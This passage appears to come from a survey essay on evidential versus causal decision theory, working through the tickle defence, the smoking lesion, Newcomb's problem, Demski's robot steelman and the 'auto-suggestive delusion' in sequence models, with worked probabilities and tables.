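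*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) makes a similar condition part of Newcomb's problem. Given her choice, nothing the player knows, including any inclination she feels while deliberating, should change her confidence that the predictor forecast it correctly. This rules out a metatickle by definition. Neal thinks that people should take both boxes in every realistic version, so he did not add the condition to help one-boxers. If the condition belongs to the problem, Eells has shown only what EDT recommends in a different problem, where the player can learn everything relevant that the predictor knew about her.

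### Cases where removing the correlation is not enough

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays more whatever the box contains, so EDT and CDT agree once the correlation disappears, regardless of how likely the player thinks it is that the box is full. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a case where that credence matters. A filmgoer is nearly sure that the popcorn vendor has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal if and only if there is popcorn, and that she almost certainly won't go for popcorn unless the signal makes her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

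EDT initially favours going. When she realises this, she becomes more confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the time her act provides no further evidence, she is nearly sure there is popcorn, and EDT still favours going. CDT, applied to her initial credence, would have favoured staying in her seat.

She seems to mistake an inclination produced by her own calculation for a sign of the signal. A generative model that included both the signal and the calculation as possible sources could avoid this, because the calculation would explain the inclination. But to use that model she would have to give up her belief that only the signal could make her go, which Eells's argument does not require.

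Khan finds a similar difficulty in a problem called Death in Damascus. Tereza must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements well, will be waiting in one of the two cities. Survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Once her choice is no longer evidence of where Death is, she should stay if her credence that he is in Damascus is below 55%, and flee if it is above. Her final credence depends on how her credences change while she deliberates. Khan proves that such details can affect the verdict here but never do in Newcomb's problem.

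In his 1981 defence, Jeffrey avoided a full account of deliberation and told agents to make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing that the agent has finally made it, no other act has a higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a player who supposes that she has decided to take one box should expect to find the million there. Taking the second box as well would then bring her another thousand, so the decision to take one box isn't ratifiable, while the decision to take both is.

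Sobel reports that Jeffrey had changed his mind by 1983 because of an example from Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Each might slip and do the opposite of what he decided, and whatever makes one slip tends to make the other slip too. A prisoner who has decided to confess therefore sees his own silence as evidence that his partner, who probably made the same decision, will also stay silent, so the decision to confess is not ratifiable. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* explains that self-knowledge doesn't help because a slip does not come from the prisoner's beliefs, desires and deliberation alone, so knowing them cannot screen it off. Sobel considers the example far-fetched, since the likely causes of a slip, such as a stroke, would rarely affect both men at once.

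### Imperfect introspection

People often misjudge their own desires. Suppose the woman deciding whether to smoke reads hers correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has the desire, and that she now reads "desire present". Her credence that she has it should be

0.8 × 0.275 / (0.8 × 0.275 + 0.2 × 0.725) ≈ 60%.

Suppose also that her act still comes about as in the population, so that it depends on her actual desire and not on her reading of it. Smoking would then raise her credence in the desire to 93%, and not smoking would lower it to 14%. Her risk of cancer is

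if she smokes: 0.932 × 33.6% + 0.068 × 6.6% ≈ 32%

if she does not: 0.144 × 33.6% + 0.856 × 6.6% ≈ 10%.

EDT now tells her not to smoke. The gap between the two risks is even slightly wider than it would be if she had not looked inward at all. Before the reading she was fairly confident that she lacked the desire, and afterwards she is less sure either way, so her act has more to tell her. More accurate introspection eventually closes the gap:

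| Accuracy of a reading of "present" | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she does not | Gap in points | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 27.5% | 7.6% | 19.9 | Do not smoke |
| 80% | 31.8% | 10.5% | 21.3 | Do not smoke |
| 90% | 32.8% | 14.0% | 18.8 | Do not smoke |
| 98% | 33.5% | 24.8% | 8.7 | Smoke |
| 100% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 0 | Smoke |

With these utilities, EDT recommends smoking once the gap is below 10 points, which requires an accuracy of about 97.5%. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking two boxes only once the corresponding gap is below 0.1 points. An agent with very good but imperfect self-knowledge might therefore smoke and also take one box, as some defenders of EDT want. But this would happen only because of the particular payoffs. If cancer were a thousand times as bad as smoking is good, EDT would recommend smoking only if she could read her desire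 with about 99.98% accuracy.

### Lewis's objection

David Lewis raised this difficulty in 1981. He accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind, but objected that "decision theory should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". He thought a partly rational agent could face a moderate version of Newcomb's problem if something other than her beliefs and desires influenced her choice, or if she could not tell quite how strong those beliefs and desires were until she acted. The woman with 80% accuracy is an example of the second case. Sobel notes that Eells also wanted a decision theory to apply to "less sophisticated agents".

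Huttegger replies that every decision theory idealises. CDT requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be too hard for her. Huttegger wants to compare the best versions of the two theories and treats who can follow them as a separate question. This answers the objection that only EDT is too demanding, but it doesn't help the woman with 80% accuracy. CDT assigns her a 22.9% risk for both acts and recommends smoking. She needs to know only that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that she would enjoy it to reach that recommendation.

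The objection has less force for agents with better access to their own goals. Fallenstein, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, points out that an AI system would know its own utility function, and therefore whether it valued the equivalent of smoking. If it updated on that fact, it would behave correctly in the smoking lesion problem. This assumes that the system has an explicit utility function it can inspect, and that its goals determine its acts.

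A better reply for human agents starts from Huttegger's point that an agent cannot be guided by a decision theory unless she can supply the utilities and credences it needs. Huttegger quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that it is unclear how people act on beliefs they cannot introspect. The woman who reads her own desire with 80% accuracy must enter a figure for how much she would enjoy smoking, and she can get it only from that reading. If her calculation then determines what she does, her act depends on the reading, which she already knows, and not on any part of the desire that she has misread. Her risk is then 22.9% whether or not she smokes, so under EDT she should smoke.

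She has conditioned on everything she knows under either assumption about her act. The principle of total evidence requires her to include the reading, but the recommended choice also depends on whether she assumes her act will follow the reading or the desire behind it.

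## The smoking lesion when the agent decides differently from the population

Suppose the woman deciding whether to smoke notices no desire or feeling that explains why people with the lesion smoke more, so the tickle defence doesn't help her. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the standard verdict that followers of EDT will refrain from smoking. But if they all refrain, smoking can't distinguish those of them who have the lesion from those who don't, and a defender of EDT can build a reply on this.

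### A population of like-minded agents

If everyone followed EDT, had the same preferences and knew the same figures, they would all make the same choice, with or without the lesion. If that choice were to abstain, people with the lesion would smoke no more often than anyone else, so there would be no reason to abstain. In the records, however, 80% of people with the lesion smoke and only 20% of the rest do. The people in the records must have chosen in some other way, so the woman should not treat herself as one of them.

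Qiaochu_Yuan made this argument in a 2013 forum post and traced it to Yudkowsky's earlier work on timeless decision theory. Sjölander (2026) makes the same point with equations in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. If everyone follows either EDT or CDT, a person's decision theory and beliefs fully determine what they do, so a lesion that affects neither cannot affect whether they smoke.

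Huw Price had defended EDT on similar grounds in *Against Causal Decision Theory* (1986), but started from one agent's reasons instead of a population. In a later example of Price's, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A bodily state that precedes migraines also makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate itself is harmless. Coco's only reason to decline it would be to avoid the news that he is in that state. This reason would explain his abstaining without reference to the state, so he can't assume that he is like other people who abstain, and he has no figures for people who abstain for his reason. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate. In *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991), Price presents this approach as the best defence of EDT.

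*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* applies the idea to smoking. Abstaining is good news about someone who can't stand tobacco, but neutral news if they abstain to avoid cancer. Critics objected that the agent can only smoke or not smoke, and that "not smoking in order to avoid cancer" is not a separate option. But her reason doesn't have to be part of the act. If she knows it, it is part of her evidence, so she must already use it under the requirement of total evidence.

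She has to apply this reasoning to both acts. Suppose she puts her risk at 14% if she abstains for her own reasons, but uses the recorded smokers' 27.5% if she smokes. The gap is then 13.5 points, and with the utilities used so far, abstaining still has the higher expected utility under EDT. She also has to recognise that if she smokes, it will be because her calculation favoured smoking. If that calculation is independent of the lesion, her risk is 14% either way.

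Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, describes the error of someone who abstains as "a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision". Price argues that if a random device assigned people to smoke or abstain, nobody would expect fewer cases of the gene among the abstainers. A deliberating agent should use the same probabilities for her own act, partly because she could defy any prediction of it. If she learned that she had the gene and would therefore smoke, she could still abstain. But her ability to break the correlation once she knows about the gene doesn't show that the gene has no influence on her while she is ignorant of it.

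The argument from like-minded agents is also incomplete. If everyone abstains, the probability of cancer given smoking is undefined. Suppose instead that people occasionally slip and do the opposite of what they decided. If slips are independent of the lesion, smoking is no evidence of it. But if 1% of people with the lesion slip and only 0.1% of the others do, about 71% of the few smokers have the lesion, and smokers' risk of cancer is 37%, compared with 14% for everyone else. This difference is larger than in the original records, even though everyone reasons identically. Identical reasoning removes the correlation between the lesion and people's decisions, but the EDT formula uses the correlation between the lesion and what they do.

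### Uncertainty about where the choice comes from

The woman may also doubt that her reasoning controls what she does. Perhaps she will go through the calculation and then do whatever the lesion inclines her to do. She can represent this doubt by mixing two of the choice models described earlier.

Suppose that with probability 0.1 her act comes about as in the population, and that otherwise it comes from reasoning unrelated to the lesion. She has not finished reasoning and thinks it equally likely to lead to either act. Her probabilities of smoking are then

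with the lesion: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53%

without the lesion: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 47%.

The lesion has a prior probability of 20%. By Bayes' theorem, its probability is

if she smokes: 0.2 × 0.53 / (0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.47) ≈ 22.0%

if she does not: 0.2 × 0.47 / (0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.53) ≈ 18.1%.

Her risk of cancer is 14.9% if she smokes and 13.2% if she doesn't. The gap has fallen from about 20 percentage points to 1.7, and EDT recommends smoking. The table shows the effect of other degrees of doubt.

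| Probability that her act arises as in the population | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she does not | Gap in points | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 0 | Smoke |
| 0.1 | 14.9% | 13.2% | 1.7 | Smoke |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 10.3% | 8.9 | Smoke |
| 1 | 27.5% | 7.6% | 19.9 | Do not smoke |

With these utilities, she should abstain only if she thinks it more than about 56% likely that her choice arises the same way other people's did. So the defence of EDT doesn't require certainty that her reasoning is independent of the lesion, although she needs more confidence when the stakes are higher. If cancer is more than about 58 times as bad as smoking is good, a gap of 1.7 percentage points is enough to make her abstain.

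Her expectations about her own reasoning also matter. With the 0.1 unchanged, suppose she is sure she will conclude that she should abstain. If she smoked, she would then know that her reasoning had not controlled her choice and that she had smoked for the same reasons as everyone else. Her risk would be 27.5% if she smoked and 13.6% if she didn't, so under EDT she should abstain, as she expected. If instead she is sure she will conclude that she should smoke, the risks are 14.5% and 7.6%. The gap is 6.8 points, so under EDT she should smoke, as she expected.

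Both expectations are self-confirming, and the records don't settle which one she should adopt. But the bad one, that she won't smoke, is fragile, because EDT recommends smoking once she thinks there is more than about a 1.5% chance that her reasoning will lead her to smoke. An agent who is still deciding should normally assign at least that probability.

### Lesions that change how people reason

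So far the agent's reasoning has been unrelated to the lesion. *Egan and Agents* uses a case from Andy Egan to show why we should not assume this when applying Price's argument. Paul could press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. He would like a world without psychopaths, though not enough to die for it. Most people think he shouldn't press. But his reason for holding back would be to avoid the news that he is a psychopath, so by Price's argument it seems he should ignore the correlation and press. That would be unwise if psychopaths are the people who reason their way to pressing such buttons.

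A lesion could work in the same way, by making people adopt a decision rule that favours smoking. Ahmed calls this suggestion absurd. The lesion also causes smoking in people who have never heard of it and don't know that smoking is evidence of anything. These people would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT, so the lesion must influence them in some way other than by changing which of the two rules they follow.

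Neal agrees that this is right for the population Ahmed has in mind, but describes a different one. Everyone in it once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated and that smoking was not the cause. They all wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained. Researchers later found that the correlation was real after all, but a randomized trial found that smoking had no effect on cancer. Interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The remaining explanation is that something like a lesion causes cancer and also makes people use a decision rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke.

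Eells ruled out such cases by assuming that the people involved are rational. Neal replies that this requires everyone to have settled the dispute between EDT and CDT correctly. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades, so at least one side has remained mistaken despite careful thought.

In Neal's case, EDT appears to recommend abstaining, because no feeling or desire reveals the lesion before the agent decides. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that sensible people get cancer more often than foolish ones, perhaps because one gene affects both thinking and cancer. That person could not avoid cancer by making foolish choices. Neal admits that a familiar criticism of non-smokers, that they "could have done better", is somewhat weaker here, because people without the lesion rarely reason in the way that leads to smoking.

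Neal's story answers Ahmed's charge of absurdity, but whether it counts against EDT depends on what the agent knows about her own decision rule. Suppose the recorded rates are unchanged and she is certain that she uses the non-smokers' rule. Her risk is then about 7.6% whether or not she smokes, so EDT recommends smoking. But a rule that recommends smoking can't be the one the non-smokers used, so she is again unlike the people in the records and can't assume that the non-smokers' low cancer rate applies to her. EDT clearly recommends abstaining only if she can't tell what kind of reasoner she is until she sees what she does.

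### Robots that do not know what they want

The AI researcher Abram Demski considered the original smoking lesion ill-posed, because followers of EDT would not smoke at the different rates it describes. Demski therefore proposed a version meant to be as strong as possible, the "smoking lesion steelman", in which all agents follow EDT and have the same beliefs but don't all act alike.

A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 units of utility from smoking, while the others lose 1 because of the expense. Every robot loses 100 if destroyed. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but none knows which kind it is. Each has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an act. The belief module can't access the utility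 function or observe the other module at work, which rules out the tickle defence.

The robots also occasionally try each act at random. Those that dislike smoking smoke only in these random trials, say 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers smoked just as rarely, smoking would be no evidence of danger, and under EDT they would choose to smoke. If they always smoked, it would be almost conclusive evidence of danger, and they would abstain. Smoke-lovers therefore settle in between, smoking about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's credence that it is a smoke-lover from about 50% to 60%, and the resulting loss in expected utility exactly equals what a smoke-lover gains from smoking.

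Under CDT, every smoke-lover would smoke. The hunter destroys the same robots whether they follow CDT or EDT, so under EDT the smoke-lovers almost always give up 10 units for nothing. The argument from like-minded agents doesn't help, because the robots share a decision rule and beliefs but have different utilities.

One reply is that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. A smoke-lover treats its own type as unknown when it estimates the danger, but uses the utilities of a known smoke-lover to value smoking. If it treated its type as unknown throughout, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (10 − 100) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50. Robots of both kinds would do this calculation and smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of anything. But the robots that dislike smoking would smoke because this change discards the information each decision module has about its own preferences.

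The same kind of ignorance can also make CDT recommend the wrong choice. Suppose half of all agents are good and half are evil, and none knows which it is. An enchanted sword is worth 10 to a good agent who takes it, but torments an evil one. Evil agents have nothing to gain and never take it, so taking the sword would show that an agent is good. A good agent that follows EDT therefore takes it. If a good agent values being evil and taking the sword at −90, its expected value for taking the sword under CDT is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it leaves the sword. Some readers of Demski's case thought this caution was reasonable for an agent with no introspection.

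Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but considers them a plausible extrapolation of current AI systems and a fair model of one way people misunderstand their own values. The case shows that EDT can fail even when its followers have correct beliefs about the whole population. It fails here because the evidence the agent conditions on leaves out a figure that helps determine the act. The problem therefore doesn't affect the woman with imperfect introspection, as long as she takes her utilities from a reading that she can also use as evidence.

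### Personal decision theory

Sjölander tries to settle which decision theory is best by separating what agents believe from what is true of them. Sjölander's structural equations specify how each variable depends on its direct causes and on an error term that stands for everything else. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking depends on the lesion, the agent's decision theory D, her subjective model M and an error term. An agent is a set of values ε for all the error terms, and the true population is the distribution of ε. M contains her beliefs about that population and may be wrong.

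Sjölander then defines three theories. Here E means an expected value, U(a) is the utility that would result if someone set the act to a, and m is the agent's own model:

- EDT maximises E(U | A = a; m), the average utility she believes people who do a have.
- CDT maximises E(U(a); m), the average utility she believes people would have if everyone did a.
- Personal decision theory maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε; m), the utility she expects that she herself would have if she did a.

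To compare the decision theories, Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can make everyone follow one theory d, for example through education, and measures the resulting average utility, E(U(d)). In the running example everyone is better off smoking, so CDT beats EDT and personal decision theory ties with CDT.

The theories lead to different choices when smoking affects people differently. Suppose 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the other 40% the reverse. Under CDT everyone smokes, so the average utility is 0.6. Personal decision theory raises the average to 1 because each person chooses the option that gives them a utility of 1.

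Sjölander proves, under two assumptions, that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory. The first is that whichever theory people follow, the part of their model that the theory uses is correct. The second is that a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. The second assumption would fail if, for example, following a theory made people anxious, or if a predictor rewarded them for following it.

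The first assumption is very demanding. In personal decision theory, it requires each agent to know exactly how well off she would be under each act, including whether she would get cancer. An agent who knew this would have little need for a decision theory, and the theorem doesn't cover how well an agent does when she is uncertain. Sjölander also defines EDT by population averages. An agent who follows this version relies on population frequencies, so the fact that CDT outperforms it doesn't count against an agent who conditions on her own case. Sjölander remarks that evidential and causal expectations coincide for an individual whose model of herself is correct, because her utility from an act is the same whether she chose it or somebody imposed it.

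### The same error in machine learning

*Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Ortega and colleagues, identifies a version of the naive agent's error in sequence models, neural networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word or an action. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells its example, in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from experts who can see where the prize is and always choose correctly. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its own pick like an expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, although the true chance is one half. *Shaking the foundations* removes the error by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model learns only from their effects. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the error "auto-suggestive delusion" and describes a remedy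 through further training. A model can first learn the structure of a task from many examples of other agents' behavior, then unlearn the delusion with little further training on data in which actions depend only on what the model itself can observe.

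## Newcomb's problem with a record of past predictions

The woman deciding whether to smoke could doubt that the cancer records applied to her, because most people in them had made their decisions in a different way. A player in Newcomb's problem also has records, which show what earlier players chose and what the predictor had forecast. The usual calculation takes the predictor's accuracy in those games as her credence that it has forecast her choice correctly. This applies a frequency from other players to her, and she has to ask whether it fits her.

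### Which accuracy matters

Let R be her credence that the forecast is correct, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever choice she makes. EDT recommends one box when

1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000,

which gives the 50.05% threshold mentioned earlier. It is so low because the million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box. If that box held $100,000, the threshold would be 55%.

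The predictor may be better at recognising one kind of player than the other. Let R₁ be the probability that the forecast is correct given that she takes one box, and R₂ the probability that it is correct given that she takes both. EDT recommends taking one box when R₁ + R₂ > 1.001, which means their average exceeds 50.05%.

The predictor's overall accuracy determines neither R₁ nor R₂. Neal cites this point from Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975). Levi took the problem to specify only that the predictor is usually right, and argued that it therefore has no determinate solution. Suppose that 95 of 100 players take both boxes, and that the predictor forecasts "both" every time. It is right 95% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. R₁ is 0, R₂ is 1, the opaque box is always empty, and a player who knows this should take both boxes under either rule. The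 philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that, when he first encountered the problem, he similarly assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by forecasting this for everybody.

A predictor can also be wrong most of the time and still give a follower of EDT a reason to take one box. Suppose it is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and 90% of players take one box. It is right only 27% of the time overall, but the expected payoff is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Neal, who uses the same 20% and 90%, doubts that every supposed follower of EDT would really leave $1,000 behind while 80% confident that the opaque box is empty.

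The size of the record matters too. Suppose a player doesn't know how the predictor works but has seen the 100 games in which the opaque box was always empty, and only five of those players took one box. If she starts with independent uniform priors for the shares of one-boxers and two-boxers who find the million, the rule of succession gives her a 1/7 chance of finding it if she takes one box and a 1/97 chance if she takes both. One-boxing is then worth about 143,000 and two-boxing about 11,300, so EDT recommends taking one box even though nobody has found a million in it. With these priors, she would need to see about 19,000 games in the same proportions before EDT recommended taking both.

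### Modelling the predictor's successes and failures

A predictor that is right 74% of the time need not be 74% reliable about anyone in particular. Suppose it can read 60% of people, and forecasts their choices with 90% accuracy whichever choice they make. It can't read the others, so it guesses by tossing a coin. Its record will show 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. For a player with evidence e who is considering act a, the model gives

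P(correct | a, e) = Σ P(g | a, e) × P(correct | a, g),

where the sum runs over the two groups g. Assume that her choice tells her nothing about her group. If p is her credence that she is in the readable group, the formula reduces to 0.5 + 0.4p.

A player who knows nothing that sets her apart from other players has p = 60%, so one-boxing is worth 740,000 and two-boxing 261,000. A player who is certain that the predictor can't read her has p = 0 and should take both boxes, because one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. But she has to be almost certain, because EDT recommends one box whenever 0.5 + 0.4p > 0.5005, i.e. whenever p is above 0.125%.

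Suppose her friends have never been able to guess what she will do, and that this is 100 times more likely for an unreadable person than for a readable one. Her credence that she is readable falls from 60% to about 1.5%, and her credence that the forecast is correct falls to 50.6%. EDT still recommends taking one box. For EDT to recommend taking both, the evidence would have to be about 1,200 times more likely for an unreadable person, or about 11 times more likely if the transparent box held $100,000. So at the usual stakes, conditioning on everything she knows about how predictable she is will seldom make EDT recommend the same choice as CDT.

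Evidence about the forecast itself works much better. Let x stand for whatever the predictor examined. Since the forecast depends only on x,

P(million | a, e) = Σ P(x | a, e) × P(million | x, e).

Her act affects this probability only by being evidence about x. If she knows x, the probability doesn't depend on her act, so she should take both boxes under EDT.

Neal finds such a case in a story that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019 to make fun of two-boxers. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, interviews contestants on a game show. She asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and the contestant says yes. The contestant's classmates have just scoffed at somebody who took one box. Neal points out that the contestant can work out that Cassandra expects her to take both boxes, and therefore that the opaque box is empty. She is almost in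 the position of a player who can see into both boxes, and she is right to take the extra thousand.

Sometimes a player can infer the forecast from her own plans. In another of Neal's examples, half the players use a random device that gives them an 80% chance of taking one box, and the other half use one that gives them a 20% chance. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee what the devices will do. It forecasts the more likely choice for each player, so its forecasts are correct for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a player who has settled on the 80% device already knows that the forecast was "one box", so she learns nothing more from the device's output about whether the million is there.

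### A predictor that could exist

Neal uses two different probabilities to set out the problem. An outside observer's probability that a forecast is correct comes from frequencies in past games. A participant's probability is also conditional on everything she knows, such as where she lives, whether she has a headache and which arguments she has just thought of. Neal's condition that nothing a player knows should change her confidence in the forecast, given her choice, can be written

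P(correct | one box, B) = P(correct | both boxes, B) = R,

where B is everything she knows and R is the predictor's accuracy in the record. If the condition holds, importing the frequency gives her the right credence.

The condition is more plausible when the predictor is very accurate. At 90% accuracy, a player might suspect that some unusual trait puts her among the 10% it gets wrong. At 99.99%, she would have to think she was very exceptional. But many philosophers have assumed that only a fantastic being could predict people well, and Neal wants a case that people can judge with ordinary common sense. He therefore describes a predictor that needs only statistics.

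This predictor sorts people into categories using facts such as place of birth, education, height and brain volume. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do, so 15% of people take one box overall. The table compares three ways of forecasting.

| Forecast | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall | EDT's advice |
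|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" for everyone | 0% | 100% | 85% | Both boxes |
| The commoner choice in each category | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% | One box |
| "One box" for all of the smaller category and a random 13.9% of the larger | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% | One box |

The first row repeats Levi's case. The third row shows the best this predictor can do if it must be equally accurate about both kinds of player, as Neal requires. Its overall record is then worse than that of a predictor that ignores the categories, but its forecasts are far more informative about what each player will do.

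The predictor also has to find out how people in each category choose. Asking them about an imaginary game would be unreliable, so Neal has it deceive a first group of recruits by telling them that they are in a real game and faking evidence that its forecasts are, say, 80% accurate. If the choices it observes don't allow that much accuracy, it tries again with new recruits and a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it announces. From then on it can tell players the truth. Neal concedes that there might be no such figure above 50.05%, but thinks this unlikely, because groups of people differ in almost every other kind of behaviour.

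An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 gives this some support. They told 40 people that a computer program had used their answers to several dozen earlier questions to predict their choice. They also said that 92% of one-boxers so far had found the prize in the opaque box, compared with 17% of two-boxers. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so its real accuracy was probably lower. But EDT would recommend taking one box even if the accuracy were only 55%.

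### What a player knows about her category

Whether the record applies to a particular player depends on what she knows about the categories. If she knows her own category and how often the predictor forecasts "one box" for it, she knows her chance of finding the million before she chooses, and Neal's condition fails. If she doesn't know her category, because it depends on something like a gene variant, the condition can hold exactly. It can hold even if she knows every other figure the predictor uses, as long as she has no other relevant information about herself.

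The cases in between require a prior for how people in each category choose. Suppose the predictor is 70% accurate and uses two categories. A player knows her own category but has no idea how its members choose, so she starts with uniform priors for the share of one-boxers in each. Neal calculates her credence that the forecast is correct by discarding the shares that would make 70% accuracy impossible and then conditioning on her own choice. If the categories are of equal size, her credence should be exactly 70%. If one contains 80% of people and the other 20%, it should be 71.7% if she is in the larger category and 63.1% if she is in the smaller.

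Facts that the predictor doesn't know have a similar effect. In one of Neal's examples, only 20% of players share some trait with her, and her credence falls to 56.2%. This happens because a predictor can be 70% accurate overall while doing badly on a minority. Her credence is well above 50.05%, so EDT still recommends taking one box.

In the most lopsided case Neal tabulates, a player in the smaller category initially expects most people in both categories to take both boxes. Her credence that the forecast is correct should be 76.9% if she takes one box and 28.7% if she takes both, so Neal's condition clearly fails. But the two credences sum to 1.056, which is more than 1.001, so one-boxing still has the higher expected value (769,000, against 714,000 for two-boxing), and EDT and CDT still conflict.

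### The impersonal game

Neal thinks players should take both boxes when the predictor works from categories, and reaches this view through a simpler, impersonal version of the game, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every player's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Players learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which.

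A player who considers the two shares equally likely, and herself typical, should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her credence that most people do is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%,

and if she takes both it is 20%. One-boxing is therefore worth 800,000 under EDT and two-boxing 201,000, just as with an 80% accurate predictor in the standard game.

In this game, one-boxers can't make their usual argument that past one-boxers left richer. Everyone in a population has the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population. Neal observes that this happens even though two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich.

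A follower of EDT can answer by considering several populations at once. The table shows two populations of 1,000 players.

| Population | Opaque boxes | One-boxers | Their average winnings | Two-boxers | Their average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most take one box | Full | 800 | $1,000,000 | 200 | $1,001,000 |
| Most take both | Empty | 200 | $0 | 800 | $1,000 |
| Both together | | 1,000 | $800,000 | 1,000 | $201,000 |

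This is Simpson's paradox again. Two-boxers do better in each population but much worse overall. With the 850 patients, a new patient who thought her choice was unrelated to her blood pressure was right to ignore the overall rates. But the player here thinks her choice is related to her population, because she has assumed that she is typical of it. Given that assumption, the bottom row is the one that matches her credences. CDT disregards that row because she can't change which population she belongs to.

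### Neal's case for both boxes and the evidentialist answer

In the standard game, many common causes may link a player's choice to the prediction. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen library lending records, church membership lists or bowling scores. The player doesn't know which of these matters or why. Neal argues that she would take both boxes if she knew the full explanation, whatever it was, so she should take both without knowing it. He suspects that people who disagree find the causes too complicated to picture and fall back on what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking.

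John Pollock gives a simpler version of this argument, in which the predictor relies on a single gene. A player who took a genetic test would choose both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concludes that she should choose both without the test. Arif Ahmed replies, in a passage that Neal quotes, that the test changes her problem, because after it her act is no longer a symptom of what is in the box. Assuming that this change makes no practical difference would mean assuming that EDT is wrong.

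Ahmed's reply can be put in terms of the formula. If k stands for the complete causal explanation, including the player's place in it, the expected utility of an act under EDT is

Σ P(k | a) × EU(a | k), summed over the possible explanations k.

Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more for every k, but the weights also depend on the act, and taking one box shifts weight towards explanations in which the box is full. The student who decided not to study reasoned as Neal and Pollock do, and overlooked that studying changed her chance of passing. Neal can reply that studying causes students to pass, while taking one box doesn't cause the box to be full. That is true, but the two schools disagree about whether this difference matters, so the argument from cases gives CDT no independent support.

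A follower of EDT also has a reason to treat this problem differently from the smoking lesion. Most people in the cancer records chose without knowing the figures, so a smoker who knows them is choosing with different information. Earlier players in Neal's game saw the same boxes as the current player, knew the same accuracy rate and had plenty of time to think. Ahmed says that nobody facing Newcomb's problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from the others who face it. If so, the current player can judge her choice and forecast, taken together, exchangeable with theirs. She then keeps the correlation because of how the records came about, regardless of which choice it favors.

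I think this is the best available reason for a model that supports both smoking and one-boxing, but it doesn't apply to every lesion. If the people in the cancer records had deliberated just as she does, as in Neal's story of a lesion that affects people's decision rules, the same judgement would lead her to abstain. Bad updating also can't explain the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Neal's player has conditioned on everything she knows and EDT still recommends taking one box, so anyone who thinks she should take both has to find the fault in EDT itself.

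### A predictor that simulates the player

Neal doubts that statistics could make a predictor 99.99% accurate. A player's choice may depend on whether she remembers a particular thing, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such events, the predictor would have to scan her brain and run a detailed simulation of her thoughts and surroundings. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a good enough one is possible. A predictor could exactly copy an AI program running on an ordinary digital computer, but Neal treats that as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

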